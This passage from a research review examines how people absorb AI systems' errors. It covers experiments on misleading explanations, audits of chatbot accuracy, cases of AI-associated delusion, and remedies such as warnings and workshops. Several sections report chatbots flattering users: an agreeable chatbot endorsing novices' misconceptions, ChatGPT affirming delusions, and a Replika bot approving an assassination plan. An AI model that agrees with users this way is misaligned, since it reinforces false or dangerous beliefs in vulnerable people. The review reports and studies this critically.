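| Students | Effect when AI was right | Accuracy when AI was wrong, without and with explanation | Effect when AI was wrong | Combined effect |
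|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent, confident | +5.0 | 18.4% → 12.5% | −5.9 | +2.1 |
| Competent, unsure | +3.6 | 22.4% → 10.0% | −12.4 | −0.7 |
| Less competent, confident | +14.9 | 8.6% → 4.9% | −3.7 | +9.9 |
| Less competent, unsure | +4.8 | 10.6% → 7.6% | −3.0 | +2.7 |

Competent but unsure students lost 12.4 points when GPT-4o was wrong, and they were the only group that explanations hurt on balance. Overconfident weak students gained the most from explanations. When GPT-4o gave them correct advice without a reason, they put 81.8% of their points on the right drug, the lowest figure of the four groups. With a reason, they put 96.7% on it, the highest. They may have been too sure of their own wrong answers to accept unexplained advice.

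This pattern matches the two-option example, but the evidence for it is weak. The analysis was exploratory, and each student saw only about four cases in which GPT-4o was wrong. Among unsure students, the competent ones lost about 9 points more than the less competent ones, but this difference was not statistically significant when tested directly. The evidence is better for the gain among confident students when GPT-4o was right, because the corresponding test was significant.

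*AI Transparency Paradox*, by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, seems to be an earlier draft of the same paper. It describes the same 3,855 decisions and also finds that explanations help when the AI is right and hurt when it is wrong, but it differs on who is harmed most. It reports that explanations do the most harm to uncertain students, "those who most need guidance", who lost 14.4 points. In the later version, the 14.4-point loss applies to cases in which the student's first choice was right. The draft also puts the average benefit of explanations at 4.3 points instead of 6.3, and the average harm at 4.6 instead of 4.9.

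Khanna and colleagues divided students into four groups by competence. From the least to the most competent group, adding a misleading explanation to wrong advice lowered the share of points students put on the right drug by 2.6, 4.6, 5.2 and 10.0 percentage points. Relative to each group's score with the same wrong advice but no explanation, the losses were 28%, 40%, 39% and 39%. The three stronger groups lost about the same proportion, and the best students lost more points mainly because their scores were higher to begin with. Even with a misleading explanation, the best students put 15.5% of their points on the right drug, while the weakest students put 9.2% there without one.

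The paper recommends showing explanations only to less competent physicians. It estimates that this would raise accuracy by 4.7 points, compared with 3.3 points if everyone saw them, but the 4.7 points is an average over only the half of the sample who would get explanations. Averaged over everyone, the gain would be about 2.4 points, which is less than the 3.3 points from showing explanations to all. Competent students as a whole probably gained a little accuracy from explanations too, although the unsure ones among them may have become less accurate.

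### When there is little accuracy to lose

Less advanced students did badly in a trial by Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. The 111 participants had finished their basic medical courses but had not begun their main hospital training. They answered 25 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. One group saw no explanations, one saw correct explanations from an AI, and one saw plausible but misleading ones, which often used true premises to support a false conclusion.

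Solan (2026) reports the results in *Study*. The table's third column is calculated from his figures for the kinds of wrong answers students gave.

| Explanations | Correct answers | Chose the particular wrong answer that the misleading explanation supported | Confidence (3-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | about 20% | 1.42 |
| Correct | 23% | about 23% | 1.90 |
| Misleading | 9% | about 64% | 1.92 |

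Misleading explanations lowered accuracy by 12 points, but they raised the share of answers that matched the AI's error by about 44 points. So roughly three-quarters of the additional matching answers replaced a different wrong answer, and measuring only accuracy would greatly underestimate the explanations' influence. The physicians in the skin-disease experiment, who were rarely right even without AI, may also have replaced one wrong answer with another.

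A misleading explanation matters even when it only replaces one wrong answer with another. A student who guesses wrong but knows she is guessing will probably look the answer up. Students given misleading explanations were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so they could no longer use their confidence to tell which answers to check.

The persuasiveness of the explanations also made a large difference. On the questions with the most persuasive explanations, 82% of students chose the answer the AI argued for, compared with 18% of students without explanations. On questions with less persuasive explanations, the figures were 42% and 23%. A student's risk may therefore depend as much on the particular error she sees as on her own characteristics.

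Teng and colleagues conclude that for novices, the harm from false explanations outweighs the benefit of correct ones. The evidence for harm is strong, but it is odd that correct explanations showed no benefit. If students followed misleading explanations 64% of the time, they should have answered far more than 23% of the questions correctly when the explanations were right. Perhaps the correct explanations described the medicine without pointing as clearly to one option. If so, the two kinds of explanation differed in more than accuracy, and the trial can't show that false explanations are inherently more influential than correct ones. With 37 students in each group, the trial could also have missed a modest benefit.

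The comparison groups help explain why Khanna and colleagues found a benefit and Teng and colleagues did not. All the students in Wuhan saw GPT-4o's recommendation, and explanations made them more willing to follow it. The students in the other trial got either an explanation or no help.

In *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) suggest that fluent, ready-made answers leave learners with shallower knowledge. This could explain why students learn little from an explanation, but not why they fail to use a correct one in front of them. The editorial contrasts the trial with a year-long survey by Xin and colleagues of 372 senior medical students who used AI under supervision. Students who used AI more later rated their understanding of it higher, and those who gave higher ratings also reported more critical thinking.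 The association was weaker among students with little experience of AI. Because the students rated themselves, the survey can't show that supervised students caught more errors.

Neither experiment tested students later without the AI, so it is unclear who keeps the most false beliefs. In Vicente and Matute's tissue-sample task, which included such a test, people varied enormously in how much of the AI's error they kept. The property professionals studied by Bauer and colleagues gave little weight to explanations that contradicted their confident beliefs. Together with the two-option example, this suggests that novices are at greatest risk of lasting harm. A competent student who gives up a right answer may remember her reasons for it and return to it later, while a novice has no other answer to return to. But no experiment described here has compared lasting harm in the two groups.

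### What else puts people at risk?

Prior knowledge is the most widely supported protection, though the studies measure different things. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026), a review, describes research by Prather and colleagues in which stronger novices could ignore an AI's poor suggestions, while struggling students could be led further astray. The statistics and mathematics experiments gave conflicting results on whether prior knowledge also protects learning, and the statistics result came from a subgroup analysis.

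Having a wrong idea may be riskier than having none. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo (2025) had novices with misconceptions work on complex problems with two chatbots. One tended to agree with the person's idea of what was wrong, and the other corrected it. People relied on the chatbot when they shouldn't have in 47.4% of interactions with the agreeable version and 3% with the other, and 71% did not notice that the agreeable one was flattering them. This harm is also easy to miss because an agreeable chatbot can't lower the accuracy of someone who is already wrong, though it does remove a chance for them to discover the mistake.

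Trust is a less straightforward risk because it also makes people accept correct advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists a general tendency to trust among the traits that affect how much people rely on AI. Statistics learners who trusted their chatbot less caught more of its errors. But trust and knowledge tend to be linked, and a learner who knows the subject may distrust the chatbot because she has already caught it making mistakes. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) mentions research by Mayerhofer and colleagues in which people who mainly used a chatbot were more confident even when their accuracy was low. Several of them said the chatbot was more reliable than a web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

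People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, seem to be harder to mislead. Jones and colleagues found that these people resisted persuasion best, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people low in this trait relied too much on AI. The Jones evidence is less direct than it looks, because the AI argued for true answers as well as false ones, and someone who resists persuasion in general will also keep some of their own mistakes.

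There is even less evidence on language background. The finding that non-native English speakers reported fewer chatbot errors comes from a subgroup of the 177 statistics learners. The nearest support is *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026), in which people tried to identify automated accounts on social media. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding bots without accusing real users, the 49 native speakers scored 0.516 and the 37 non-native speakers 0.153. But the native speakers may have known more about the American topics the bots were discussing, and spotting a bot is different from spotting a false explanation. Men and women scored about the same, which doesn't support the idea that women are generally easier to mislead, though women's practice scores fell more in the statistics study.

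A lack of feedback is a better-established risk factor than any of these traits, because Jones and colleagues randomly assigned who saw the correct answers. It also depends on the situation, so it can put even people who reason well at risk if they have no other way to check the AI. But feedback doesn't always protect people. In the Wuhan experiment, students were told they would see the right answer at the end of each case, and misleading explanations still lowered their accuracy.

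## How often does this happen outside the laboratory?

The experiments show how a wrong answer affects the person who receives it. In ordinary life, the harm also depends on how many questions people ask about subjects they don't know, how often the answers are wrong, and how often people fail to notice. The product of these three is the number of false answers that people accept. Surveys give a fair idea of how many people ask such questions. Error rates vary greatly with the kind of question, and there is little evidence on how often ordinary users miss an error.

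### What people ask chatbots about

By February 2026, 49% of American adults had used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024. These figures come from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 people, as cited in Guskin and Schreier's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026). About a quarter of users relied on chatbots daily, and people mainly used them to search for information, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026).

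Many of the questions are medical. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on another Pew survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. A quarter of American adults, or more than 60 million people, used chatbots to diagnose symptoms, and 15% used them to help decide whether to see a doctor. Most people who use chatbots this way can't tell whether a plausible diagnosis is correct.

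Of the people who used chatbots for health, 95% found the information at least somewhat helpful. Users seem to know that an answer can feel helpful without being right. Healthcare Dive reports that in a separate Pew poll, only 18% rated chatbots as extremely or very accurate on health.

People who used chatbots for health were more likely than others to be under 50, well off and college-educated. Their education may not protect them much, since a degree in an unrelated field, such as law, doesn't teach people how to diagnose symptoms.

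### Error rates depend on the questions

Some auditors test chatbots with questions people ordinarily ask. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a large test of news answers by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, covers civic questions. Other auditors start from known falsehoods. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false stories online. Full Fact (2026) asked about fake pictures and false claims circulating at the time.

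| Audit | Questions | Systems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | 30 core questions about current news | Free default versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity | 45% of about 3,000 answers had a significant problem |
| Full Fact, civic questions | 22 questions, asked daily for ten weeks | Several leading chatbots | Many reliable answers, some outdated or too general |
| NPR and NewsGuard | 30 questions about 15 false stories | ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access | About three-quarters of answers debunked the story |
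| Full Fact, false claims | Neutral questions about fakes and false claims | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 | 39 major errors in five months |

The 45% in the news audit includes answers with problems other than factual errors. According to Popular Information, the journalists rated accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the assistant kept opinion apart from fact. Sourcing was the most common problem. The EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems in 31% of answers, so significant factual errors must have been less common than that. Gemini accounts for much of the 31%. It had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, which leaves an average of about 17% for the other three assistants if each gave the same number of answers.

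The news questions were ordinary, but they concerned recent events, such as an earthquake in Myanmar. A model's training text may contain little or nothing about such events, so error rates on settled subjects such as school physics are probably lower. The assistants were also improving. According to ASIS International, 51% of answers had significant problems in an earlier BBC study, compared with 37% about eight months later.

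No chatbot repeated the core misinformation about sensitive subjects when answering Full Fact's civic questions. They made more mundane mistakes, presenting old figures as current or describing a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. Which?, a British consumer organisation, found similar mistakes in answers about travel. For example, ChatGPT said that visitors to Europe's Schengen states must have travel insurance. People who don't need a visa can go without it, but a reader would have to know that already to notice the mistake.

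NPR and NewsGuard ran a harder test, using stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. For each story, they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. A Google spokesperson fairly objected that such questions are "rare", so the failure rate of about one in four is weak evidence of how often chatbots fail in everyday use. But NPR also ran the questions through ordinary search engines, which most audits don't do. The chatbots failed less often than the search results, so someone who switched from a search engine to a chatbot would have seen fewer unchallenged falsehoods about these stories.

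The AI summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary links below them. People see these summaries without choosing to use AI, so surveys of chatbot use probably understate exposure. NPR also cites researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, who found that about one in nine factual claims in Google's summaries had no support in the cited sources. Only a small fraction of those claims were made up, and the rest lacked citations.

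We can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors Full Fact found without knowing the total number of answers. They would be 8% of 500 answers but 2% of 2,000. Many of the errors involved pictures or videos, which are hard to verify. Some came from Gemini 2.5 models, although the test also included the newer 3.1 Pro. The audit does show that errors can persist. Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro identified a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission as real, and did so again after Full Fact published its correction.

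Error rates also differ between chatbots. The Decoder reports that when NewsGuard tested ten models on known falsehoods in August 2025, Claude repeated them in 10% of cases and Inflection's model in 57%. No single figure can describe how often "AI" is wrong, and none of these audits estimates the error rate for questions about symptoms, which millions of people ask.

### From experiments to everyday use

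Many experiments use an AI that is wrong far more often than current chatbots are on ordinary questions. The AI in Vicente and Matute's tissue-sample task was wrong on a sixth to a quarter of the samples, and another that answered film questions was almost always wrong. Researchers use high error rates to keep the number of participants manageable. If an AI got 2% of its answers wrong, a participant who asked 25 questions would see half an error on average, so the experiment would need a huge number of people.

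A rough calculation shows what low error rates could mean for one person. Suppose she asks 20 questions about subjects she doesn't know. If each answer has a probability e of being wrong, and she misses an error with probability m, her chance of accepting at least one false answer is

1 − (1 − e × m)²⁰

The value of m is a guess. The table uses 50% because McVerry reports that nearly half of Liao and Sundar's participants checked when they could. It also uses 85% because the statistics learners failed to report about 85% of errors.

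| Share of answers that are wrong | She misses half of the errors | She misses 85% of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 16% |
| 5% | 40% | 58% |
| 20% | 88% | 98% |

So a chatbot could be right 95% of the time and still leave about half of such people with at least one false answer they didn't question. Most of those answers would be trivial. The calculation also treats errors as independent, but real errors are probably concentrated in obscure subjects. The table would then overestimate the risk for someone who asks about common illnesses and underestimate it for someone who asks about a rare one.

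### Do people check less when errors are rare?

The table holds m fixed, but people may become less careful as chatbots improve. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise his paper about poetry workshops on environmental change. Claude reported that poetry boosts memory by 27%, but the study had not looked at memory. Illingworth caught the error only because he had written the paper. Invented references have since almost disappeared in his own use, and he worries that as mistakes become rarer, people stop looking for them.

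That is one person's impression, but some experiments are consistent with it. Jones and colleagues found that people were easier to mislead after seeing proof that an AI had been right, and Møller and colleagues found that participants rarely checked the videos even after their AI began giving false answers. Neither experiment compared an AI that is wrong 2% of the time with one that is wrong 20% of the time, which would test the idea directly.

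Carelessness can do only limited damage, because people can't accept more errors than the chatbot makes. Suppose a chatbot's error rate falls from 20% to 10%. If people used to miss 85% of the errors, they accepted 17 false answers in every 100. Now they would accept at most 10, even if they stopped checking altogether. Halving the error rate could lead people to accept more false answers only if they had been catching more than half of the errors, and the statistics learners caught far fewer. A more accurate chatbot will therefore almost certainly leave beginners with fewer false beliefs per question, though they may hold the remaining ones more firmly.

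The total number of false beliefs could still rise, because people ask more questions when the answers are good. The share of American adults who are users grew from 33% to 49%. If each person asked as many questions as before, that growth alone would cancel out a one-third fall in the error rate.

### What individual cases can show

A few people have developed serious false beliefs during long conversations with chatbots. Nautilus describes a 26-year-old woman who came to believe, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that her dead brother had left behind a digital avatar that she could unlock. According to Longreads, she had no history of psychosis and received hospital treatment at the University of California, San Francisco. Hers was the first case of AI-associated psychosis published in a peer-reviewed journal.

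*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (Nielsen and Osler, 2026) recounts another case from press reports, in which ChatGPT repeatedly affirmed a man's delusion that his mother was poisoning him. He killed her and himself in Connecticut in August 2025.

Court records contain less extreme examples. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for legal research, and the judge found that the brief contained citations and quotations that didn't exist. The lawyer had professional training in the subject he asked about, but he evidently didn't look the cases up.

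These cases prove that a chatbot can take part in forming or sustaining a false belief, and chat logs can show how the conversation developed, but neither can show how common this is. The Human Line Project, which collects such reports, had documented almost 300 cases, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). That is tiny compared with the number of users, but it includes only cases that someone recognised and reported. Dramatic beliefs reach hospitals, courts and newspapers, but a false definition that a student learned from a chatbot does not, so these cases are least informative about the kind of error that is probably most common.

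The cases also can't establish that chatbots caused the psychosis. Suppose one adult in 5,000 would develop psychosis for the first time in a given year even if chatbots had no effect. That would still include 26,000 of the about 130 million American chatbot users. Nielsen and Osler argue that if chatbots could cause psychosis in healthy people, we might expect far more cases. But they also note that nobody has done systematic research, so it isn't known whether the number of cases has risen.

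### Can people "hallucinate with AI"?

The philosopher Lucy Osler argues that counting a chatbot's false statements misses part of the problem. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025; published in a journal in 2026) starts from distributed cognition, the theory that thinking can extend beyond the brain. The standard example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. He relies on it so heavily that some philosophers count it as part of his memory.

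In Osler's view, a tool becomes more a part of someone's thinking the more they trust it, the more readily they can consult it and the more it adapts to them. A chatbot can score highly on all three. If it introduces an error while helping someone remember or plan, Osler attributes the resulting "hallucination" to the person and the chatbot working together.

Unlike a notebook, a chatbot can also agree with its user. When two friends remember an event together, each one's agreement helps convince the other that it happened that way. Osler thinks chatbots offer similar confirmation, even for beliefs the user brought to the conversation. Her main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who told his companion chatbot on the app Replika that he was an assassin and planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot replied that he was well trained and that the plan could work. In December 2021 he went to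 Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow.

Osler's argument shows that the audits are incomplete, because neutral questions reveal only the falsehoods that a chatbot introduces, and Chail supplied his own. NPR's leading questions and Bo's experiment with an agreeable chatbot come closer to testing cases like his.

*Speaking to No One* (2026) replies that a chatbot doesn't literally share anyone's delusions. This may not refute Osler, who locates the delusion in the interaction, whether or not the chatbot believes anything. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) raises a more serious problem about causation. Radio and television have shaped the content of people's delusions without necessarily causing them. An encouraging reply also doesn't by itself show that it made a person more delusional than a different reply would have, especially since contradicting a delusion often doesn't work. Chail had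 a clinical diagnosis of delusional thinking. His chat logs show that the chatbot agreed with him, but we can't tell from them what he would have done if it had objected.

In later work, Nielsen and Osler doubt that "AI psychosis" is a new disorder, pointing out that a patient in 1810 believed a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him. They are now more concerned with "existential drift", a gradual change in what feels real to someone who still thinks they share a world with other people. A person could drift without holding any particular false belief, so a test of domain knowledge might not detect it.

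## What protects people from learning an AI system's errors?

People who ignore an AI can't learn its errors, but they also miss what it gets right. So a good remedy has to make people accept wrong output less often without making them reject correct output.

Suppose the dermatology trainee's program is right on 80 of 100 photographs and she follows it every time. A warning then makes her ignore a quarter of its answers, right and wrong alike, so she ignores five of its 20 errors and 20 of its 80 correct answers. If she is right on half of those 25 photographs on her own, her score falls from 80 to 72.5.

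Few researchers have also tested people after taking the AI away, so most of the evidence concerns decisions, not what people learn.

### Warnings before people start

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments with their tissue-sample task, in which the AI was always wrong about one kind of sample (the critical samples). In Experiment 1 (175 students), one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. Experiment 2 (198 people) tested a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. Experiment 3 (243 people) repeated Experiment 2 and added a group that read the warning but did the task without the AI. The table shows how often people misclassified the critical samples.

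| Experiment | Message | With the AI | After the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | None | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | None | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

After the AI was gone, people who had read about its errors had error rates 12, 14 and 9 points lower in the three experiments than people who had read nothing. The difference was not significant in Experiments 1 and 3 after correction for multiple comparisons. But the average difference across all three was about 12 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 17, so warnings probably reduce carry-over, at least for a few minutes.

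Warnings don't clearly eliminate the effect of an AI's errors. Vicente and Matute point out that in the last phase of Experiment 3, the warned group did not differ significantly from the group that never had the AI. However, the warned group's error rate was exactly halfway between those of the other two groups. Before correction for 36 comparisons, the p-value for its difference from the group without AI would have been about .04. The warning also made little difference while people still had the AI.

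Overestimating the AI's accuracy doesn't seem to be why people followed it. In Experiment 1, those who read nothing about accuracy made the most mistakes, even though their average estimate of the AI's error rate, 22%, was the closest of the three groups' to the true 17%. People can't use an overall error rate to tell which answers to reject.

Warned people did as well as the others on samples the AI got right, but they could have done so while ignoring the AI, because people can sort these samples almost perfectly without help. On a harder task, warnings might make people do worse by leading them to reject correct answers. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people trust a model less even though the model was fair.

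### Caveats inside the answers

People may forget a warning they read once, so some researchers have put one in every AI reply. *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, by Bo, Kumar and colleagues, describes a 2024 classroom trial in which 199 computer science students used a tutor based on GPT-4. The students answered a hard database question alone, then revised their answer with the tutor's help. For about half of them, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to check the information.

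The tutor often gave poor advice on this question. Students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 when they revised their answers, while their confidence rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. Those who saw disclaimers lost 0.05 marks, compared with 0.14 for those who didn't, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation (p = .06). The students who saw disclaimers also wrote slightly longer messages to the tutor, perhaps because they were explaining their own thinking. Because the tutor's advice was often poor, the trial can't show whether disclaimers would also have discouraged students from following good advice. It also didn't test students later without the tutor.

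Li and colleagues tried two changes to a chatbot that sometimes made mistakes in science and technology lessons. One version always expressed uncertainty. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Li and colleagues suggest that designers need to keep learners engaged when they stop using the chatbot. The other version gave shorter replies, which helped learners notice errors that involved faulty logic but did not lead them to consult other resources more.

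A caveat on every answer can't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and hedges on all 100. A learner who distrusts hedged answers has to distrust everything. If the chatbot hedges on only 12 of the wrong answers and 8 of the right ones, she can set those 20 aside and avoid most of the errors while losing a tenth of the correct answers.

Mark Steyvers and colleagues tested hedges of this more selective kind. According to UC Irvine (2025), they matched the wording of answers to the model's internal confidence, so that low-confidence answers began "I am not sure", and this helped people judge which answers were accurate. The method depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong. A program that has learned to rely on rulers might be very confident that a harmless mole is cancerous because there is a ruler beside it.

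### Lessons about how AI fails

Reading about a chatbot's limitations may not be enough to protect people from its errors. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned some high school seniors to read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. The students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations, and the text did not significantly reduce this share. According to a summary by the University of Warwick, it did make students ignore more of the correct recommendations.

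A longer, practical lesson had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15. Some had attended a two-hour workshop that explained how language models fail and had them practise judging and improving prompts and answers. Two days after the workshop, all the pupils worked on six science problems, each with a suggested prompt. Half of the prompts left out important information.

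Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for the others. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted good prompts (74.4% for workshop pupils and 79.2% for the others). After using a poor prompt, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others, and their final answers were modestly better.

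These pupils still had the AI when they wrote their answers, so the results don't show what they learned about science. The researchers also assigned whole classes by timetable and excluded 27 workshop pupils who missed the test. Mistakes may also have been easier to spot in this task than in the maths puzzles, because a pupil can see that a prompt leaves out part of the exercise without knowing the answer, but usually has to solve a puzzle to see that a solution is wrong.

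A more targeted approach is to teach people which subjects a particular model gets wrong. Mozannar and colleagues tried this, but it didn't make people more accurate when they answered questions with GPT-3.5-turbo's help. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. They suspected that people had learned when to avoid the model but couldn't answer the questions themselves in those cases.

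Researchers asked 20 participants, mostly doctoral students and their friends, only whether they would use an AI model for each of 20 questions. The participants then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of them became better at predicting its failures, and the average improvement was large, at 0.88 standard deviations (Cohen's d). But there was no control group that judged the questions twice without studying the descriptions, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions again.

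The lesson also made people worse at predicting failures in some subjects. Their accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on general facts, but fell from 50% to 8% on machine learning and from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. It also fell in anatomy and statistics. People had apparently applied the descriptions to questions they didn't fit.

Even a correct description of where a model fails can lead people to give up correct answers. Stringham and colleagues considered a subject worth teaching about if the model gave at least one wrong answer for every two right ones. At that threshold, someone who stops using the model for that subject misses two correct answers for every error she avoids. She gains only if she can get more than two-thirds of the questions right another way.

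Better models may have fewer error patterns to teach people about. On a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5-turbo had five skills that met the threshold, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. Teaching people not to rely on GPT-4o for that skill would have left them exposed to almost 90% of its mistakes.

### Feedback, money and other remedies

In experiments by Jones and colleagues, ground-truth feedback made people follow a reliable adviser more than an unreliable one, but it also made them easier to mislead when the reliable adviser was wrong.

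In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave's paper on "cognitive surrender", people solved puzzles with tempting wrong answers and could ask an AI that was sometimes wrong. In the third experiment, half of the 450 people could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. They rejected 42% of the faulty advice, while the others rejected 20%. Accurate advice still helped them, so they weren't just ignoring the AI. Because the same people got both the bonus and the feedback, the effects of the two can't be separated.

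Money alone had a smaller effect on the film questions, since people who don't know an answer can't get it right just by trying harder. In three experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, paying for accuracy raised the share of correct answers among people with the AI by 5 to 7 percentage points. In Study 3, this brought their share to 16%, compared with 27% for people without the AI who were offered the same payments.

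The table compares these remedies with others from earlier experiments.

| Remedy | Reduced acceptance of wrong output? | Preserved acceptance of correct output? | Tested later without the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning before use | Probably | Unclear, task too easy | Yes, minutes later |
| Disclaimer in each reply | Probably | Not tested | No |
| Text about ChatGPT | No | No | No |
| Two-hour workshop | Yes, for poor prompts | Yes, for good prompts | No |
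| Answering before seeing the AI | For some physicians | No overall change in accuracy | No |
| Ground-truth feedback | Yes, if the AI had a bad record | Yes | No |
| Payment for accuracy | Somewhat | Unclear, AI almost always wrong | No |
| Button to verify a reply | It lowered trust | Not tested | No |
| Withholding explanations | Yes | No | Yes, soon afterwards |

In the investment game run by Bauer and colleagues, people made better decisions afterwards if they had seen only the AI's predictions, without explanations. But withholding explanations has a drawback while the AI is available, because explanations helped the students in Wuhan accept correct advice. It is unknown whether most of the other remedies prevent false beliefs or just wrong decisions.

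### Why "check the answer" helps beginners least

Common advice is to check what an AI tells you. A quick way is to compare its answer with what you already know, but that works only if you know something about the subject.

Suppose an AI answers 100 two-choice questions and gets 20 wrong. An expert who is right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, will disagree with it on 18 of its errors and 8 of its correct answers. The AI is wrong in 69% of these disagreements, so they are a good guide to which answers need checking. A beginner who is guessing will disagree with it on 10 errors and 40 correct answers. The AI is wrong in 20% of those cases, the same as its overall error rate, so disagreeing doesn't help her find the errors, and she would have to look up every answer.

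Few people will do that. Even the statistics learners, who had a textbook and a search engine, missed most of their chatbot's errors. Links to sources can make checking easier, because a beginner can see whether a page supports a claim even if she can't judge the claim herself. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations increased trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while clickable sources made people more likely to rely on correct suggestions and less likely to accept incorrect ones.

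It is riskier for a beginner to ask the chatbot to check her reasoning. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) found that people's mistakes carried over into the AI's advice during a conversation, which made both the advice and their final performance worse. Training in AI literacy and prompting made the AI less likely to copy people's incorrect rankings directly, but didn't stop their errors from spreading. A beginner who describes a false idea and asks for an opinion may therefore get back a better-written version of the same idea.

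### Should people learn the basics first?

In the tissue-sample task, people who had already learned and practised the correct rule still followed many of the AI's errors. Teaching people the basics before they use AI makes sense if checking depends on knowledge, but it may not be enough to protect them.

The closest test of delaying AI access in a real course is *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), a randomised trial with 153 students learning to write proofs. About half got access to AI help two homework assignments before the others. They scored 2.56 points higher on that homework, but on a midterm exam without AI they averaged 70.0, compared with 71.5 for those still waiting. That difference wasn't significant, so the delay had no detectable effect on what students could do alone. Both groups had already completed four assignments without the AI, so the trial didn't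 test what happens when students have it from the first day.

How people use an AI may matter more than when they get it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high school students. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved the students' performance in maths practice by 48% but lowered their scores by 17% on a later exam taken without it. According to the Constructive Dialogue Institute's *The Difference Between Generic AI and AI Designed for Dialogue* (2026), students who had an AI tutor with teaching safeguards showed no such decline.

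In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems, and those with an AI could type "answer?" to get a solution. The people who had the AI did worse than the control group once they had to work alone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that across trials with 1,222 people, this kind of harm was concentrated among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. But people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may already have been more motivated.

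Early access to AI can also help. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), people who could use AI during a learning session scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on a later test. The gains were mainly in the middle of the score range, and the lowest scores hardly changed. This fits the idea that people need some knowledge to benefit from AI, but the lowest scorers may have differed in other ways, such as effort.

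These course and practice trials measured how much people learned, not whether they picked up the AI's particular mistakes. To test whether learning the basics first protects people, researchers would have to teach some beginners the basics before giving them an AI with known errors, give other beginners the same AI straight away, and later check both groups for those errors.

Some evidence supports a smaller step, trying each problem before asking for help. Bo and colleagues cite an experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which GPT-4's explanations helped people learn, especially if they had attempted the problems first. But the database students in the disclaimer trial had also answered alone first, and the tutor still led many of them to abandon correct answers.
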